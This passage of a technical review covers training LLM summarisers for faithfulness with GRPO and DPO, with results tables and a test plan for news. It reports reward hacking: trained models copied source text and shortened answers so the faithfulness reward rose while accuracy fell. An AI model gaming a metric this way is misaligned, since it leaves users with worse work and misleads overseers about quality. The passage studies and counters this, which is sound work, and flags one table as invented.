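Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind FeedSum, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 7B on CNN/DailyMail in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*. The rewards came from UniEval, an automatic measure of four qualities. They also tested their own variant, hypervolume optimisation (HVO), which subtracts the group's lowest score for each quality and then multiplies the four results. Multiplying favours balanced summaries, whereas adding would let a high score for fluency make up for a low one for consistency with the article.

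| Model | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 0.820 | 0.890 | 0.932 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.922 | 0.954 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HVO | 0.926 | 0.961 | 0.951 | 0.934 | 0.943 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, no extra training | 0.843 | 0.918 | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.897 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no extra training | 0.840 | 0.967 | 0.945 | 0.934 | 0.921 |

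These gains are hard to interpret because UniEval supplied both the rewards and the test scores, and there were no human ratings. The researchers also report that summaries collapsed in length when UniEval was the only reward. They added a reward for length:

$$\frac{1}{1+(x/16)^2}$$

Here x is the difference between a summary's compression ratio (article length divided by summary length) and the average ratio for human summaries. If the average is about 14, as the dataset's typical lengths suggest, a summary half the usual length has a ratio of 28 and scores 0.57. A copy of the whole article has a ratio of 1 and scores 0.60. The formula therefore discourages very short summaries but does little to stop long copied ones. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) also combines its main reward, for covering the right topics, with a length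 reward.

A model rewarded for faithfulness can copy heavily. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 9B to answer questions from retrieved passages. This task differs from summarisation but has the same weakness. The reward was the share of sentences that an automatic checker marked as supported. Exact match, in the last column, checks for the expected short answers.

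| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO, penalty on drift | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO, penalty on copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 1.7% | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 6.1% | 43.8 |

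Every method raised the reward but lowered exact match. GRPO's near-perfect score came from very short, mostly copied answers. DPO did less damage, and using pairs whose two answers copied about equally cut the rise in copying from 15 points to 6. Anyone building faithfulness pairs for news can match them in the same way, although this doesn't eliminate the rise in copying.

Pham and colleagues reward only what the model writes itself. A sentence gets credit if the passages support it, it isn't copied, and it says more than the question does. They also compare individual sentences within a group instead of whole answers. Across four models and five datasets, this typically cut the error rate in the models' own sentences by 38% and produced 46% more supported ones, without the extra copying. AI judges rated the answers about as highly as answers from before training.

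Direct comparisons between pairs and groups on summaries are less common. *GVPO++* (2026) compares DPO with a group-based method on TL;DR, using Qwen2.5 1.5B and summaries sampled from the model itself. The group method did better with the reward model, three AI judges and crowdworkers. This is useful evidence for a small model on Reddit posts, but it doesn't show that groups would make a news summariser more faithful.

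### Whether the gains persist in larger models

Fine-tuning on pairs seems to improve faithfulness less when the starting model is already good. On XSum, Ye and colleagues found much smaller AlignScore gains for LLaMA and DeepSeek than for BART and GPT-J. In Lakara and colleagues' work with planted errors, the advantage over SFT had disappeared at 3 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't explain this, because LLaMA had half as many parameters as GPT-J but started 26 AlignScore points higher. Better training before release probably matters more. In FeedSum, by contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on pairs overtook a 70-billion-parameter model that wasn't, but much of the gain was in conciseness.

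Larger models may still have more to learn even when their measured gains are small. In tests on summaries of several news articles, *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5's factual consistency score fell from 0.473 at 7 billion parameters to 0.444 at 32 billion and 0.429 at 72 billion. Llama 3's score rose from 0.398 at 3 billion to 0.455 at 70 billion.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, people rated summaries by five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against human-written ones. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a 5-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence. Most of the texts weren't news, but the result suggests strong models could still improve on the qualities that faithfulness and coverage pairs target.

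It is uncertain whether pairs can provide that improvement. The summarisers trained on pairs in these experiments had at most 11 billion parameters. The best evidence for larger models comes from code, where DPO still improved a 72-billion-parameter model by about 2 points when the rejected solutions came from smaller models. A strong summariser will probably gain only a little, so its developer needs a test precise enough to detect a small improvement.

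### A test plan for news

The test needs at least two sets of articles, one from the training source and one from other outlets. Some articles should be newer than the model's training data, so the model can't have seen them or their summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* found that the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew with freshly written summaries.

The trained model should be compared with three baselines: the starting model, the same model after SFT on the chosen summaries, and the starting model with several samples per article and a scorer to pick the best. The third baseline shows whether training was worthwhile. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, extend this approach by assembling a summary from the best sentences of several candidates. On Multi-News, which has several articles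 per summary, this raised Llama 3 8B's score on MiniCheck, a faithfulness measure, from 60 to 83 without retraining. ROUGE fell, but in a blind evaluation people preferred the selected summaries more often, despite slightly lower coherence.

Faithfulness should be tested with a measure that was not used to label the pairs. In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) did this for conversation summaries, using a separate error detector to check each claim after GRPO training. Two automatic measures can still share a bias, such as a preference for copied text, so a person should also check a sample of the summaries sentence by sentence.

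The results should show copied sentences separately from sentences the model wrote itself. The figures below are invented, but the error rates in the first row are close to those Pham and colleagues report for question answering, where human labellers judged 2% of copied sentences and 12% of the models' own sentences to be unsupported.

| Summariser | Sentences copied | Copied sentences supported | Own sentences supported | All sentences supported |
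|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 98% | 88% | 90% |
| Trained on the first set of pairs | 70% | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| Trained on the second set of pairs | 20% | 98% | 94% | 95% |

Both trained models gain 5 points overall, but the first one only copies more, and its own sentences are as unreliable as before.

Coverage needs a separate score, preferably based on a list of key facts that someone has drawn from the article rather than the reference summary. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) provides a rubric for AI judges of CNN/DailyMail summaries, with scores from 0 to 5 for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. For this purpose, the rubric also needs a rule for scoring a single serious error such as "three months". Such an error has no obvious score now, because a 4 for faithfulness allows minor unsupported details and a 3 means several unsupported statements.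 The judge should also come from a different model family than the summariser.

The developer should report the average summary length with every result. If the two models' averages differ much, the developer can estimate the scores at equal length, as Stiennon and colleagues did, but only within the range of lengths that both models produce.

Finally, people who didn't label the training pairs should compare the summaries in random order, with the article in front of them and without knowing which model wrote which. They should rate faithfulness and coverage before giving an overall preference. With 100 articles, the win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even a result like LLaMA's 42% could be due to chance. With 400 articles, the margin is about 5 points. If the trained summariser is more faithful but loses the overall comparison, the developer should read its summaries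 that lost to see whether they left out something readers needed or were merely written less confidently.
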